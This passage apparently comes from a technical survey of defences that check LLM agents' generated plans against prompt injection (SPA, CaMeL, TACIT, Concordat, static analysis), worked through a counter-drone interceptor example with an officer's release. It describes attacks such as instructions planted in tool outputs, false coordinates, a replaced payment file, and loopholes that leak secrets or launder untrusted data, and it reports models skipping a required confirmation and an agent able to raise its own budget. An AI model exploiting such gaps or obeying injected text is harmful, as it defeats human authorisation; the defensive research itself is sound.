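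Under these rules, line 5 of the counter-drone plan becomes two nested conditions, and `inside` becomes a separate tool call. The plan can no longer update `outcome` and log it once at the end, so it needs a log call in each of four places: when T17 is not a drone, when it is outside the zone, when the officer withholds the release, and after a launch. Every path in the Python version reached the single log line, but here the planner could omit one of the four calls.

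In return, the checker can trace all the data in one pass. Every value has a confidentiality label, which records how secret it is, and an integrity label, which records how far it can be trusted. The checker computes a label for each step:

```
label(step) = label(branch) ⊔ label(x1) ⊔ ... ⊔ label(xn)
```

The values `x1` to `xn` are the step's inputs, and `label(branch)` reflects the decisions that led to the step. The symbol ⊔ combines labels by keeping the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity. Each tool has a maximum confidentiality it may receive and a minimum integrity it requires. If a tool call violates either limit, SPA rejects the whole plan. For example, a track marked secret cannot go into an unclassified log.

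The label on a tool's result combines the step's label with a fixed label for that tool, so a web search always returns untrusted data. The quarantined model's output takes the label of its input, so a summary of an untrusted report is also untrusted.

Each condition adds the labels of the values it compares to `label(branch)`, and the checker applies the result to both branches. A monitor that watches only the branch actually taken can miss an influence, as in this fragment, which leaves out the release:

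```
hold = False
if kind == "aircraft":
    hold = True
if not hold:
    send_interceptor(track.position, 1)
```

If the report leads to "drone", the assignment `hold = True` never runs. A monitor that marks a variable only when it changes would still treat `hold` as trusted, even though the report determined whether to launch. Garby and colleagues found this gap in CaMeL, where the same method can reveal whether a bank balance exceeds a threshold. SPA closes the gap by examining both branches in advance and preventing either branch from changing variables outside it.

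SPA does not conflict with Rice's theorem, because it checks only whether the labels obey the rules, which is a property of the plan's text. It does not determine whether the report can really change the launch, so it raises false alarms. For example, SPA would reject a plan that launches in both branches of a test on `kind`, even though the report makes no difference to the outcome.

### Fewer attacks, but far fewer completed tasks

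Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, with 949 attack runs per configuration. They also built a multi-query version that splits each task into two to five requests. Later requests can reuse stored results, which keep their labels, so a position taken from a report in the morning is still untrusted in the afternoon.

| Setting | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
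| Single request, no flow check | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single request, with flow check | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-query, no flow check | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Multi-query, with flow check | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The 0.2 percent amounts to about two runs. Girrens and Wang describe two runs in which SPA rejected the plan but AgentDojo still recorded a successful attack.

On single requests, the flow check prevented four successful attacks out of 949 and reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. But the benchmark understates what the check can prevent. Girrens and Wang used only one attack, which plants instructions in tool outputs, and a planner that has already finished its plan never reads them. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking section and found that in 97 of them the attack needed tool calls or file reads that would never appear in a plan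 for the user's task. An enemy who knows that the plan is fixed would supply false coordinates instead of instructions, and this benchmark contains few attacks of that kind.

The loss of completed tasks comes mainly from the integrity rule. The check stopped about 53 percent of single-request trials, typically because a plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that requires trusted input. Many ordinary tasks require this, such as paying a bill, where the agent has to take the amount from a document that somebody else wrote.

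SPA is also stricter than it needs to be, because it applies one requirement to all of a tool's arguments together. *Trident* (2026) sets a separate requirement for each argument, so a payment may use an untrusted amount from an invoice if it is under a cap. For `send_interceptor`, a similar rule could require a trusted position and limit the number of interceptors to one.

The planner in these tests was gpt-5.4-nano, a small model. A stronger model would probably complete more tasks, but the same rule would still apply. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with the larger GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 banking runs without its policies and 18 with them.

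A planner that knows the labels can avoid some rejections. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) added this knowledge to FIDES, a Microsoft defence that also tracks labels. With the model o3-mini, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed without human intervention rose from 50.1 to 59.1 percent.

### The counter-drone plan with labels

Suppose the duty officer counts as trusted, like the radar, and `send_interceptor` requires trusted input. In defect 2, the position comes from the report, so SPA rejects the plan without needing any special rule about positions. It also rejects the correct plan, as the labels in this shortened version show:

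```
kind = classify(report)                       # untrusted
if kind == "drone":                           # branch now untrusted
    release = request_release(track)          # untrusted
    if release == "granted":
        send_interceptor(track.position, 1)   # requires trusted input
```

Whether the plan enters the branch depends on the report, so every step inside the branch counts as untrusted. That includes the officer's answer, because the plan requests it only when the report indicates a drone.

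A checker that ignored branches and followed only the data going into each call would accept the correct plan, but it would also accept this one:

```
side = side_from(report)                      # quarantined model
if side == "west":
    send_interceptor(WEST_POINT, 1)
else:
    send_interceptor(EAST_POINT, 1)
```

Both positions are constants from the trusted plan, but the contents of the report determine which one is used. With enough branches, the report could set the position to any point on a grid.

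The labels do not help with the other defects in the code, because a shortcut based on radar distance, a loop over radar positions and the constant `SOUTH_ZONE` all involve only trusted data. Defect 5 is different because its program is the correct one and SPA rejects it. The rejection shows the cause of the accident, since T17 was identified from an untrusted report.

### Whether a human release can raise the label

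SPA cannot make an untrusted value trusted, and Girrens and Wang leave that to future work. Other systems allow it through endorsement, an explicit step that raises a value's integrity label. In Garby and colleagues' language, an endorsed value can never be more trusted than the branch in which the endorsement happens. If untrusted data determined which branch runs, endorsing a value there has no effect.

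Under this rule, the release in line 6 of the counter-drone plan comes too late, because the report has already determined the result of line 5. This is a real weakness because, although the officer can stop a wrong launch, if an enemy's report describes an attacking drone as a civil aircraft, the track is filtered out and the officer never learns of it.

The release can count if it comes before the plan uses the report in a decision:

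```
if inside(track.position, NORTH_ZONE):        # radar only, trusted
    answer = confirm_and_release(track, kind) # officer's answer, endorsed
    if answer == "drone, release granted":
        send_interceptor(track.position, 1)   # accepted
```

The officer now sees every track in the zone and the report's classification. SPA's current rules would still reject this version, because the untrusted `kind` is passed to the officer's tool and lowers the label of the answer. To accept it, the system has to treat the officer's answer as an endorsement.

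There is a good argument for doing so, because under military rules the officer makes the decision and is accountable for it, and the operator wanted the report to inform that decision. Garby and colleagues argue similarly that a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file has already chosen to trust the file, and that the endorsement records that choice. Using the model Qwen3.7-plus, their own agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with endorsement and 30 without endorsement.

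Kolluri and colleagues let a user endorse a whole email, so that an agent can carry out ten tasks listed in it after one confirmation instead of ten. If the officer's release endorsed the whole report in the same way, the coordinates in it would become trusted too, and defect 2 would pass the check. *PerMIT* (2026) limits each confirmation to one exact value for one tool, which suits a weapon better. However, the confirmation lasts for as long as the system keeps the value, whereas a release for T17 should expire within seconds or minutes.

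Another approach limits how much the untrusted text can influence the result. The quarantined model can give only three answers here, so endorsing one lets through at most log₂ 3 bits (about 1.6) of influence from the report. Garby and colleagues describe such a limit for endorsements in general. The limit prevents the report from supplying coordinates, but a single bit of influence is enough to cause an airliner to be shot down.

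The argument against counting the release is that the officer in defect 5 has only the report that misled the quarantined model, so the release adds authority but no information. Attacks on the agent built by Garby and colleagues succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both times in a similar way. The user asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the plan endorsed the new contents. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that a decision should depend only on the task-relevant content of untrusted data. This would exclude a hidden instruction to answer "drone" but not a false description of the aircraft, which is relevant to the task.

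There is also little evidence about how well people perform this role. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a human approves legitimate actions and stops harmful ones, but did not test this with users. They warn that frequent requests lead people to approve without careful thought, and under the reordered plan the officer receives requests about more tracks than under the original. They suggest showing people where each piece of data came from. For T17, the officer's screen would then show that the word "drone" came only from an unverified report.

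## Static analysis of the program text

Static analysis examines a program's text to work out what the program can do, without running it. The labels in SPA are one form of it. Simpler analyses only confirm that a plan is well formed. More thorough ones calculate which values a variable can take, and therefore how many interceptors a plan could launch.

### Syntax, tool names and arguments

The first check is parsing, which turns the text into a tree of statements and rejects anything that breaks the grammar. In one pass over the tree, the checker then compares every call with a list of tools that gives each tool's name and the number, types, and permitted ranges of its arguments. If the plan calls a nonexistent tool, such as `launch_interceptor`, or leaves out a required argument, such as the number of interceptors, the checker rejects it before any tool runs. If the list is correct, the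 only false alarms come from bad calls on branches that can never run.

*An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeBot, a system that makes checks of this kind for household robots. The model writes in a small command language, and a compiler looks for three levels of error. Lexical errors include a number with two decimal points, and syntactic errors include a `forward` command with two arguments instead of one. Semantic errors include undefined variables, values of the wrong type and missing prerequisites. For example, `goto` is valid only after `slam`, the command that starts the robot's mapping and localisation. The compiler continues past the first error and gives the model the line number and cause of each one it finds.

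The prerequisite rule has the same form as "no launch before a release", but branches make such rules harder to check. A checker that only read the text from top to bottom would miss defect 1 if the planner put the release request in the first arm of the branch and the shortcut in the second.

With VeBot, five language models each succeeded on more than 88 percent of 35 simulated tasks, while no rival method reached 60 percent. In 15 tasks on a real robot, the smallest model, Qwen-8B, succeeded on 80 percent with VeBot and 33 percent with only Python's error messages. The compiler's share of this gain is unknown because VeBot also checks each movement against the robot's map during execution. A task counted as a success if its program ran without errors or failures, so a program that fetched the wrong object without an error could count.

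An alternative that takes less work is to put the requirements in the prompt. In *GSCE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) told a model that writes drone code to use only the listed functions and to avoid infinite loops, but nothing enforced either instruction before the code ran.

Interface checks accept all five defective versions of the counter-drone plan, because every call names a real tool and passes it valid arguments.

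### Pattern rules

A pattern rule searches the tree for a shape that somebody has marked as dangerous. A rule that rejects any call to `send_interceptor` inside a loop would catch defect 3, but it would also reject a loop that always stops in time and accept a plan with five launch calls written one after another. More patterns would close some of these gaps, but there are always other ways to write the same behaviour. CodeShield uses pattern rules, and it missed about a third of the faults in the STELP test. To do better, a checker has to calculate what the code does.

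### Defect 3 with ranges of values

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, runs a program on sets of possible values instead of single values. The simplest sets are intervals. If an integer variable lies in [2, 6], adding 10 puts it in [12, 16], so the checker doesn't need to try the five values separately.

Suppose the officer has released two interceptors for T17, and the planner writes the loop from defect 3. The checker adds a counter of its own, `launched`, which the plan can read but not change:

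```
for p in track.last_positions:
    send_interceptor(p, 1)      # checker: launched = launched + 1
```

The specification is that `launched` never exceeds 2. The checker needs three operations:

```
[a, b] + 1       =  [a+1, b+1]
[a, b] ⊔ [c, d]  =  [min(a, c), max(b, d)]
[a, b] ∇ [c, d]  =  [a if c >= a else -∞,  b if d <= b else ∞]
```

The operation ⊔ merges the ranges from two paths that meet, as it merged labels in SPA. At the top of the loop, the path that enters the loop meets the path that returns from the previous round. The length of the list is unknown, so the range keeps growing:

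| | Range at the top of the loop | Range after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | [0, 0] | [1, 1] |
| After merging once | [0, 1] | [1, 2] |
| After merging twice | [0, 2] | [1, 3] |
| After widening | [0, ∞) | [1, ∞) |

Without a shortcut, the merging would never end. Widening (∇) compares the old range with the new one and sets any bound that is still changing to infinity. The table shows widening applied late so that the growth is visible, but a checker can widen after the first merge. Another round then gives [1, ∞), which already lies within [0, ∞), so the analysis stops. The range after the launch includes 3, 4 and every larger number, so the checker correctly rejects the plan. A model checker can instead follow the loop round by round.

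A guard changes the result:

```
for p in track.last_positions:
    if launched >= 2:
        break
    send_interceptor(p, 1)
```

The range of `launched` at the top of the loop still widens to [0, ∞). But the plan launches only if `launched` is below 2, so the checker cuts the range to [0, 1] just before the launch. After the launch, the range is [1, 2], which satisfies the specification however many positions the radar has stored.

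If the planner writes `if launched == 2` instead, the plan is just as safe, since the counter rises by one each time and cannot skip 2. But removing 2 from [0, ∞) leaves a gap in the middle, which an interval cannot represent. The range therefore stays at [0, ∞) and becomes [1, ∞) after the launch, so the checker rejects a safe plan. It would have accepted the plan if it had merged twice before widening, because removing 2 from the end of [0, 2] leaves [0, 1]. The planner can also fix the problem by changing `==` to `>=`, if the error message shows which bound is missing.

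Ranges also help with two of the other defects. For defect 1, the checker can keep a flag that changes from 0 to 1 only after a test in the plan confirms that the release equals "granted". On the shortcut, the flag is still [0, 0] at the launch, so the plan fails the check. For defect 4, the test in line 5 limits the drone's latitude to the range of the southern zone, but the specification from the order requires the northern range. This works for rectangular zones, but a slanting border would cause false alarms. Defect 2 needs labels, because a false position can lie within the permitted range.

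### The Linux eBPF verifier

For more than a decade, Linux has analysed untrusted programs before running them. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic, monitor performance or enforce security rules. A faulty program there could crash the machine or expose its memory, so a verifier inside the kernel checks each program as it loads.

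*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes how the verifier works in a release candidate of kernel 7.1. An eBPF program has eleven registers, each holding a 64-bit number. For each register, the verifier keeps four ranges of possible values, which cover signed and unsigned readings of all 64 bits and of the lower 32. It also records which bits are certain. For example, the pattern 01x0 means that the value is 4 or 6. Branches narrow the ranges, so if `r1` is in [5, 15] and passes the test `r1 > 10`, its range becomes [11, 15].

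The verifier's rules cover more than memory access. *Is BPF just a worse version of WebAssembly?* (daroc, 2025), by an editor at the Linux news site LWN, lists several others. For example, a program must release every lock it takes and must not sleep while it holds one. Like "no launch before a release", these are rules about the order of calls.

Unlike the interval analysis of defect 3, the verifier usually keeps paths separate where they meet. When it cannot determine which way a branch will go, it follows both. State pruning, described in LWN's *Verifier-state pruning in BPF*, makes this practical. The verifier skips the rest of a path if an earlier path has already reached the same instruction in a state that covers the new one.

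The eBPF verifier stops after analysing one million instructions, and an instruction that lies on eight paths can count eight times. The number of instructions a program may contain therefore depends on its branches, as *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) explains. Programs from users without special privileges also have a fixed limit of 4,096 instructions.

Linux has allowed bounded loops since version 5.3, but the verifier still analyses each iteration. Vishwanathan and colleagues tested it with a three-instruction loop. At 50,000 iterations the verifier analysed 150,013 instructions, and at 350,000 it hit the limit and rejected the program. Branches use up the limit much faster. For a chain of 16 two-way branches, built so that no two paths ended in the same state, the verifier analysed 393,224 instructions, and a chain of 18 exceeded the limit.

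In *Loops handling by BPF verifier and what should we do about it?* (2025), Eduard Zingerman, who works on the verifier, names two further weaknesses of the tool: its widening is too crude, and it has no bounds for loop counters. In *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (2026), Zingerman proposes to verify ordinary bounded loops without going through every iteration. Until the verifier can do this, programmers have to rewrite some natural loops with special helper functions.

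On ordinary programs the verifier is fast. Vishwanathan and colleagues measured 5,563 program configurations:

| Programs | Configurations | Instructions analysed, average | Time, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel's own tests | 3,334 | about 2,600 | 21 ms |
| Cilium, a networking system | 2,229 | about 14,200 | 174 ms |

These are civilian programs, mostly for networking. A ten-line plan with three possible endings is much smaller than either average, so a similar analysis should take a few milliseconds.

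### When the eBPF verifier rejects safe programs

The verifier also illustrates the problems that false alarms cause. Suppose the interval for register `r1` is [0, 15], but the register's known bits fix its value at 15. The test `r1 <= 10` cannot succeed, although the interval alone allows it. An older version of the verifier followed the impossible branch and cut the interval to [0, 10]. It then raised the lower bound to 15 to agree with the bits, which produced the meaningless interval [15, 10]. It could not represent "no possible value", so it reset the register to "any value" and continued analysing code that could never run.

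Developers patched individual cases of this fault for more than three years. In one incident, Cilium's valid programs failed verification when machines restarted, and a whole cluster of servers lost its network connections. Vishwanathan and colleagues wrote five safe programs, each with an unsafe operation on a branch that never runs, and the unmodified verifier rejected all five. Their version first checks whether any value fits both the intervals and the known bits, and it accepted all five. The extra check made verification 1.48 percent slower, and the mainline kernel now includes the check's central operation.

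Other rejections come from the way a program is written. According to a talk covered by LWN, the LLVM compiler quite often turns C code into correct eBPF instructions that the verifier cannot analyze, so some developers write parts of their programs in assembly language. *In search of a stable BPF verifier* (Alden, 2025) reports that new kernels can also break programs that used to work. An armed force that updated its checker would have the same problem, and would need to run a library of known good plans through each new version before relying on it. Verifier updates also keep introducing bugs that let unsafe programs through, according to Sun and Su's *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*.

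### PREVAIL: merging paths

PREVAIL, another verifier for eBPF programs, merges execution paths where they meet and widens the ranges of values it tracks at loops. Gershuni, Amit and colleagues developed it because following every path was becoming impractical as programs grew (*Simple and Precise Static Analysis of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, 2019). Microsoft's eBPF for Windows uses PREVAIL (*PREVAIL: Understanding the Windows eBPF Verifier*, 2023).

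Merging saves time but loses information about which values occur together. The counter-drone loop shows the problem if the planner keeps a counter of its own:

```
sent = 0
for p in track.last_positions:
    if sent >= 2:
        break
    send_interceptor(p, 1)      # checker: launched = launched + 1
    sent = sent + 1
```

The guard limits `sent` to [0, 1] at the launch. But intervals describe each variable separately, so the checker cannot use that limit to find an upper bound for `launched`, whose interval widens to [0, ∞). The checker therefore rejects the plan even though it is safe.

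PREVAIL avoids this by using a zone, a kind of set that also records limits on the differences between variables, in the form X − Y ≤ C. Both counters start at 0 and rise together, so `launched - sent <= 0` is true at the start of every round, and widening preserves it. After the guard, `sent` is at most 1, so `launched` is also at most 1. The launch raises `launched` to at most 2, so the checker accepts the plan.

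Gershuni and colleagues found that verifying real programs often requires tracking such differences between variables. A typical eBPF program reads from a network packet of unknown length, so the verifier has to show that each read falls before the end of the packet. Plain intervals failed on 64 of 192 real programs, whereas zones failed on only one. Octagons and polyhedra, which describe sets in more detail, took longer and proved nothing that zones could not.

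PREVAIL verified each program in at most 5.2 seconds. The Linux verifier was faster on all of them, but the comparison favours it because developers had already adjusted these programs until the Linux verifier accepted them. On a test program that compared two pairs of strings in succession, the Linux verifier's time rose steeply with string length and it hit its limit at 69 characters per string, while PREVAIL's time grew in proportion to the length. PREVAIL also accepted the original versions of nine safe programs that developers had rewritten to satisfy the Linux verifier. In one case, the Linux verifier had relied on pattern matching that covered the test `data + X > data_end` but not its opposite, `data + X <= data_end`.

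The 2019 version has two drawbacks for checking an agent's programs. It proves that a loop is safe but not that it ends, though the second proof is unnecessary if the planning language allows loops only over finite lists. It also used too much memory to run inside a kernel, which matters less on a command post's server than on a small drone.

For plans as short as the counter-drone example, it is practical to follow each path separately, except through loops over long lists. This avoids most false alarms caused by merging paths. A checker could follow branches separately and widen only at loops, but it would still need zones for the plan with two counters.

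### What the checks find in generated drone programs

Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026), in *AeroEval*, tested program checks on code that a language model wrote for civilian drone missions. AeroEval examines each program, flies it in a simulator, examines the flight, and returns any fault to the model for another attempt. Ordinary code carries out only part of this:

| Check | Carried out by |
|---|---|
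| Syntax | Python parser |
| Names of functions and services | Ordinary code with a list of what the platform offers |
| Order of calls | Language model |
| Agreement with the requested mission | Language model |
| Flight path in the simulator | Language model, or a numerical comparison if a reference path exists |

The first four checks form the code validator, and the last is the trajectory validator. The main comparison used five types of mission, including parcel delivery, farm surveys and tracking a person, with ten runs of each and up to three retries per run. The success rate was 44 percent with the code validator alone, 56 percent with the trajectory validator alone, and 88 percent with the full system.

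The 44 percent includes the effect of two kinds of judgement by a language model, and no configuration used only the parser and the list of functions, so the effect of static analysis alone is unknown. Even the whole code validator may have added little. Without any validation, the same generator succeeded in 34 percent of 50 runs, and with samples this small, a difference of ten points could be chance. The full system's improvement is too large to be chance, but its 88 percent success rate may be somewhat high, because a run counts as successful when both validators accept its program, and the trajectory validator accepted three of twelve flights that experts had rejected.

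Without the code validator, four of ten search-and-track runs contained invalid calls to the drone's interface. Checking calls against a list of the interface's functions is certain to catch these errors. But of the 293 programs generated in the main experiment, 151 passed the code validator and only 48 passed every check. When the code validator was the only check, the drone flew straight into a building in eight of ten delivery runs. The validator could not detect this fault because it depends on where the building stands.

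The fault in the farm surveys resembles defect 4. In all ten runs with the code validator alone, the drone started from the wrong edge of the field, although the mission description named the right one. The language model o3-mini, which had written the programs, also compared them with the request and missed the mistake every time. If somebody had turned the required edge into a range of starting coordinates, an interval check could have found the fault without a simulator.

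AeroEval is also too slow to check plans for responding to an approaching drone. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 500 metres in 25 seconds, while the median time for one AeroEval attempt ranged from 49 to 585 seconds depending on the mission, excluding the simulation. A complete run took between about two minutes and 2.4 hours. The code validator accounted for at most 30 percent of the time and the trajectory validator for at most 25 percent. Parsing and looking up function names take a negligible part of AeroEval's time, so a checker for urgent plans could keep both and replace the language model's judgements with formulas and ranges.

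## Types and capabilities

Interval analysis can catch defect 1, the launch without a release, by following a flag through the plan. A type checker can enforce the same rule more simply if engineers build the rule into the tools. A type describes a set of values and the operations a program may apply to them. The checker starts from each tool's signature, which gives the types of its arguments and result. It works out a type for every expression in the plan and rejects the plan if a call receives an argument of the wrong type.

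If the type system is sound, a plan that passes the check never gives a tool a value of the wrong type, whichever path it takes. The checker reads each line once instead of following every path, so its running time usually grows in proportion to the plan's length. However, an ordinary type checker does not distinguish between values of the same type. It accepts defect 4 because `NORTH_ZONE` and `SOUTH_ZONE` are both zones.

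### A release that only one tool can create

A type can also represent authority. In programming languages, a capability is a value that code must hold before it can perform some action, and that the code cannot make for itself. The officer's release becomes such a value if the tools have these signatures:

```
request_release(track)  -> Release | Denied
position_from(report)   -> TextPosition
send_interceptor(release: Release, position: RadarPosition)
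```

Positions in a radar track have the type `RadarPosition`. Only `request_release` can create a `Release`, and only if the officer agrees. Each release covers one interceptor, so the launch tool no longer takes a number. The middle of the plan becomes:

```
answer = request_release(track)              # Release | Denied
if isinstance(answer, Release):              # in this branch, a Release
    send_interceptor(answer, track.position)
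```

If the planner left out the test in the second line, the checker would reject the launch because `answer` might be `Denied`. The signature therefore also rules out a plan that requests a release and ignores the reply.

Defects 1 and 2 are now type errors:

```
if track.distance < 500:
    send_interceptor(track.position)             # defect 1: no Release

send_interceptor(answer, position_from(report))  # defect 2: TextPosition
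```

The planner can repair the first error only by requesting a release, because no other tool produces a value of that type.

This works only if the language offers no way around the types. Many languages let a programmer override a type with a cast, build an object through reflection, or pass `null` in place of any object. A planning language must allow none of these. It must also prevent the planner from building a `RadarPosition` from two numbers, since the numbers could come from the report. If a plan needs to aim at where the drone will be in five seconds, the tool library has to calculate that position.

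Ordinary type checking covers data flow but not the branches that choose between values. A plan could use the report to choose between the radar positions of two tracks, and both would have the right type. It could also use a release for T17 with the position of T18. Engineers can prevent the second error by storing the track in the release and having the launch tool look up the position, so that the planner doesn't supply one.

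### A release used twice or too late

Defect 3, the loop that launches at every stored position, still passes:

```
for p in track.last_positions:
    send_interceptor(answer, p)              # the same release each time
```

In most languages a program can use a value any number of times. Linear types require it to use a value exactly once, and affine types at most once. Under either rule the checker rejects this loop, because the second round would use the same release again. It rejects the loop even if the list always holds one entry, a false alarm that interval analysis also raises.

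*Token Budgets* (2026) uses affine types in the language Rust to stop agents from exceeding their budgets. It explains that linear types fit badly because they require the whole budget to be used, but a program that stops early because of an error should be free to drop what is left, and a small task may not need it all. The choice matters more for a weapon. If T17 turned away, an affine release could go unused, but a linear release would require the plan to launch anyway unless there were also a tool for handing the release back.

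Without affine types, the launch tool can mark a release as used and reject any attempt to use it again. Waiting until run time to catch the reuse does little harm in this case, because the officer did authorise the first interceptor.

Run-time enforcement also works for agents that choose one call at a time and so have no plan to type-check. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) borrows from typestate, a kind of type system in which the operations available on an object depend on its current state. At each turn, the software offers the model only the tools allowed in the current state. The test used an airline's rule that an agent must get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking, with simulated customers who pressed the agent to skip the question. When the rule was only in the prompt, gpt-4.1 broke it in 13 of 50 tasks and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 29 of 128 runs. Under Concordat, neither model broke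 it, and the number of completed tasks did not change significantly. The absence of violations was guaranteed, because the software and the scoring look for the same words. The violations in the prompt-only runs are more informative. In the first Haiku run, 8 of the 13 tasks with a violation still received full marks because the booking ended up as expected.

Concordat's gate would be too loose for a weapon. It counts "yes, but not that one" as approval, and it stays open until the customer's next message, so one "yes" can cover several changes. The library handles budgets more strictly, deducting whatever one agent gives another from the first agent's budget, but an early version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its own allowance. A type checker assumes that the code that creates releases is correct, so a similar bug there would defeat the check.

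The launch tool has to check at run time whether a release has expired, because the type checker finishes before the plan starts. Types can still require the plan to handle expiry. If `send_interceptor` returns `Launched | Expired`, the checker can reject any plan that has no branch for `Expired`.

### CaMeL: capabilities attached to data

CaMeL attaches permissions to the data that a plan handles and checks them while the plan runs. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that CaMeL repairs a flaw in his earlier design, which separated the planner from a quarantined model. Under that design, an attacker could not add a step to the plan but could still change its data, such as the address the agent sends a document to.

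CaMeL runs the plan in its own interpreter, which records where each value came from (its sources) and who may see it (its readers). A value computed from others inherits their records. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a Python function that checks the call, its arguments and their records, then allows or denies it. In Willison's example, a plan may email only a trusted address, and the system can ask the user about any other address.

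A policy for the original launch tool could look like this:

```
def send_interceptor_policy(position, number):
    if "report" in position.sources:
        return deny("position comes from the report")
    return allow()
```

With defect 2, the plan reads the radar and the report and requests a release from the officer. The quarantined model then extracts coordinates from the report, and the interpreter records the report as their source. The policy then denies the launch call, so no interceptor flies. But the officer has already granted a release and may assume that an interceptor is on its way. All of CaMeL's capability checks happen during execution, so anything the plan did before the refused call has already taken effect.

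Limits on who may read a value protect secrets in a similar way. If only the operations room may read the track, a policy can stop the plan from copying it into a log that others can read.

A policy cannot detect defect 1 from the original arguments, because a position and a number do not show whether the officer agreed. CaMeLoT adds a check on the order of calls before the plan runs. The launch tool could instead require a release as an argument, but CaMeL would detect a missing release only at the launch.

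### CaMeL's results and limits

CaMeL, using the model o4-mini, completed between 62.5 and 81.4 percent of the tasks in each of AgentDojo's four areas. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed about half the tasks in three areas but 1.4 percent in travel. Tallam and Miller give a completion rate of 67 percent for the whole benchmark. They attribute many of the failures to rules that treat all untrusted input as equally risky.

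Very few attacks succeeded. Garby and colleagues discuss the two successful attacks from the original evaluation. One used the same replaced payment file that defeated their own agent. CaMeL's designers do not aim to stop this kind of attack. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews containing the attacker's text, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack.

When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, attacks succeeded in none of the 588 attacked runs that finished with policies on and in 5 of the 622 that finished with policies off. The policies prevented few attacks and roughly halved the number of completed tasks, but as with SPA, few of the benchmark's attacks supply false data.

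CaMeL's designers acknowledge, in a passage Willison quotes, that somebody has to write and update the policies and that frequent requests for approval tire users. The design also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), every tool's result format must be fully described, because the planner writes code to process the results before it receives any.

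CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete, and its designers called formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work. Besides the branch that SPA handles in advance, Garby and colleagues found other faults that such a proof would expose. In one, inserting an untrusted value into a text template makes the result trusted. If the launch tool accepted text, a plan could therefore pass the policy above by formatting coordinates from the report as text. Another fault is a leak through the ordinary program that starts a new attempt after a refusal. A policy's decision to refuse a call can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of the secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

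*ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt. It attributes this to the time needed to write a program, rewrite it after errors and call the quarantined model. Using published response times for GPT-4, Tallam and Miller estimate that a task with ten emails could take more than ten seconds. Most of this delay comes from language models, so checking programs earlier would not remove it.

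### TACIT: capabilities recorded in types

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that checks permissions before an agent's code runs. The agent writes the code in Scala 3, and TACIT treats files, network connections and other means of acting on the world as capabilities. Capture checking, an experimental feature of the language, records in each value's type which capabilities the value can use. For example, a function that takes text and writes it to the file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means that it returns nothing useful. A function of type `String -> Unit`, without braces, is pure, which means that it can use no capabilities and therefore has no side effects.

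TACIT uses pure functions to protect sensitive data. The agent receives this data in a wrapper, `Classified[T]`, which it cannot open. It can only pass a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the contents and wraps the result. The function must be pure, so it cannot print the contents, save them or send them anywhere.

The same wrapper can hold an untrusted report. In the port of AgentDojo to TACIT, the tools that read files, emails and web pages return wrapped values. If `launcher` is the capability to send interceptors, the compiler treats two versions of defect 2 as follows:

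```
val p = report.map(text => position_from(text))          // Classified[Position]
launcher.send(release, p)                                // error: still wrapped

report.map(text => launcher.send(release, position_from(text)))

// error: not pure
```

The wrapper also restricts branching on wrapped data. Outside `map`, the plan cannot test whether a wrapped `kind` equals "drone", and inside `map` it cannot launch. The correct plan therefore fails the check, as it does in SPA. To pass, the plan must send the wrapped classification to a release tool that shows it to the officer and returns an ordinary `Release`. TACIT allows this because a person with the right clearance can hold a capability to open the wrapper.

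Capture checking can also limit where a capability exists. Suppose a tool asks for the release and then runs a block with a launcher that is valid only inside that block. The compiler rejects any attempt to return the launcher or store it in a function for later use. This excludes defect 1, because no launcher exists outside the block, but not defect 3, because the types record which capabilities code can use but not how often.

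Agents have to write in a "safe mode" that forbids casts and reflection and makes the compiler track `null`. The trusted library has about 1,000 lines, and each new set of tools needs a few hundred more. Machine-checked soundness proofs exist for the underlying type system, but not yet for safe mode as a whole.

The main safety test used a software project with a directory of passwords and confidential documents. Odersky and colleagues combined 12 ordinary tasks with ten prompt injections and added 11 direct requests for the secrets. With the wrapper, neither model revealed a secret in 131 trials. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The agents could still work with the confidential documents when the wrapper was in place. Claude completed 99.2 percent of the ordinary-task trials with the wrapper and 83.3 percent without it, while MiniMax completed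 90.0 percent with it and 88.3 percent without it.

Writing typed code lowered performance little, if at all, on other civilian benchmarks. On the customer service tasks of τ²-bench, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On software repairs, one model's score fell from 43.3 to 41.7 percent. The compiler checked a typical piece of code in under a second once it had warmed up. Between 0.3 and 7.9 percent of pieces needed a retry, and one or two attempts were usually enough.

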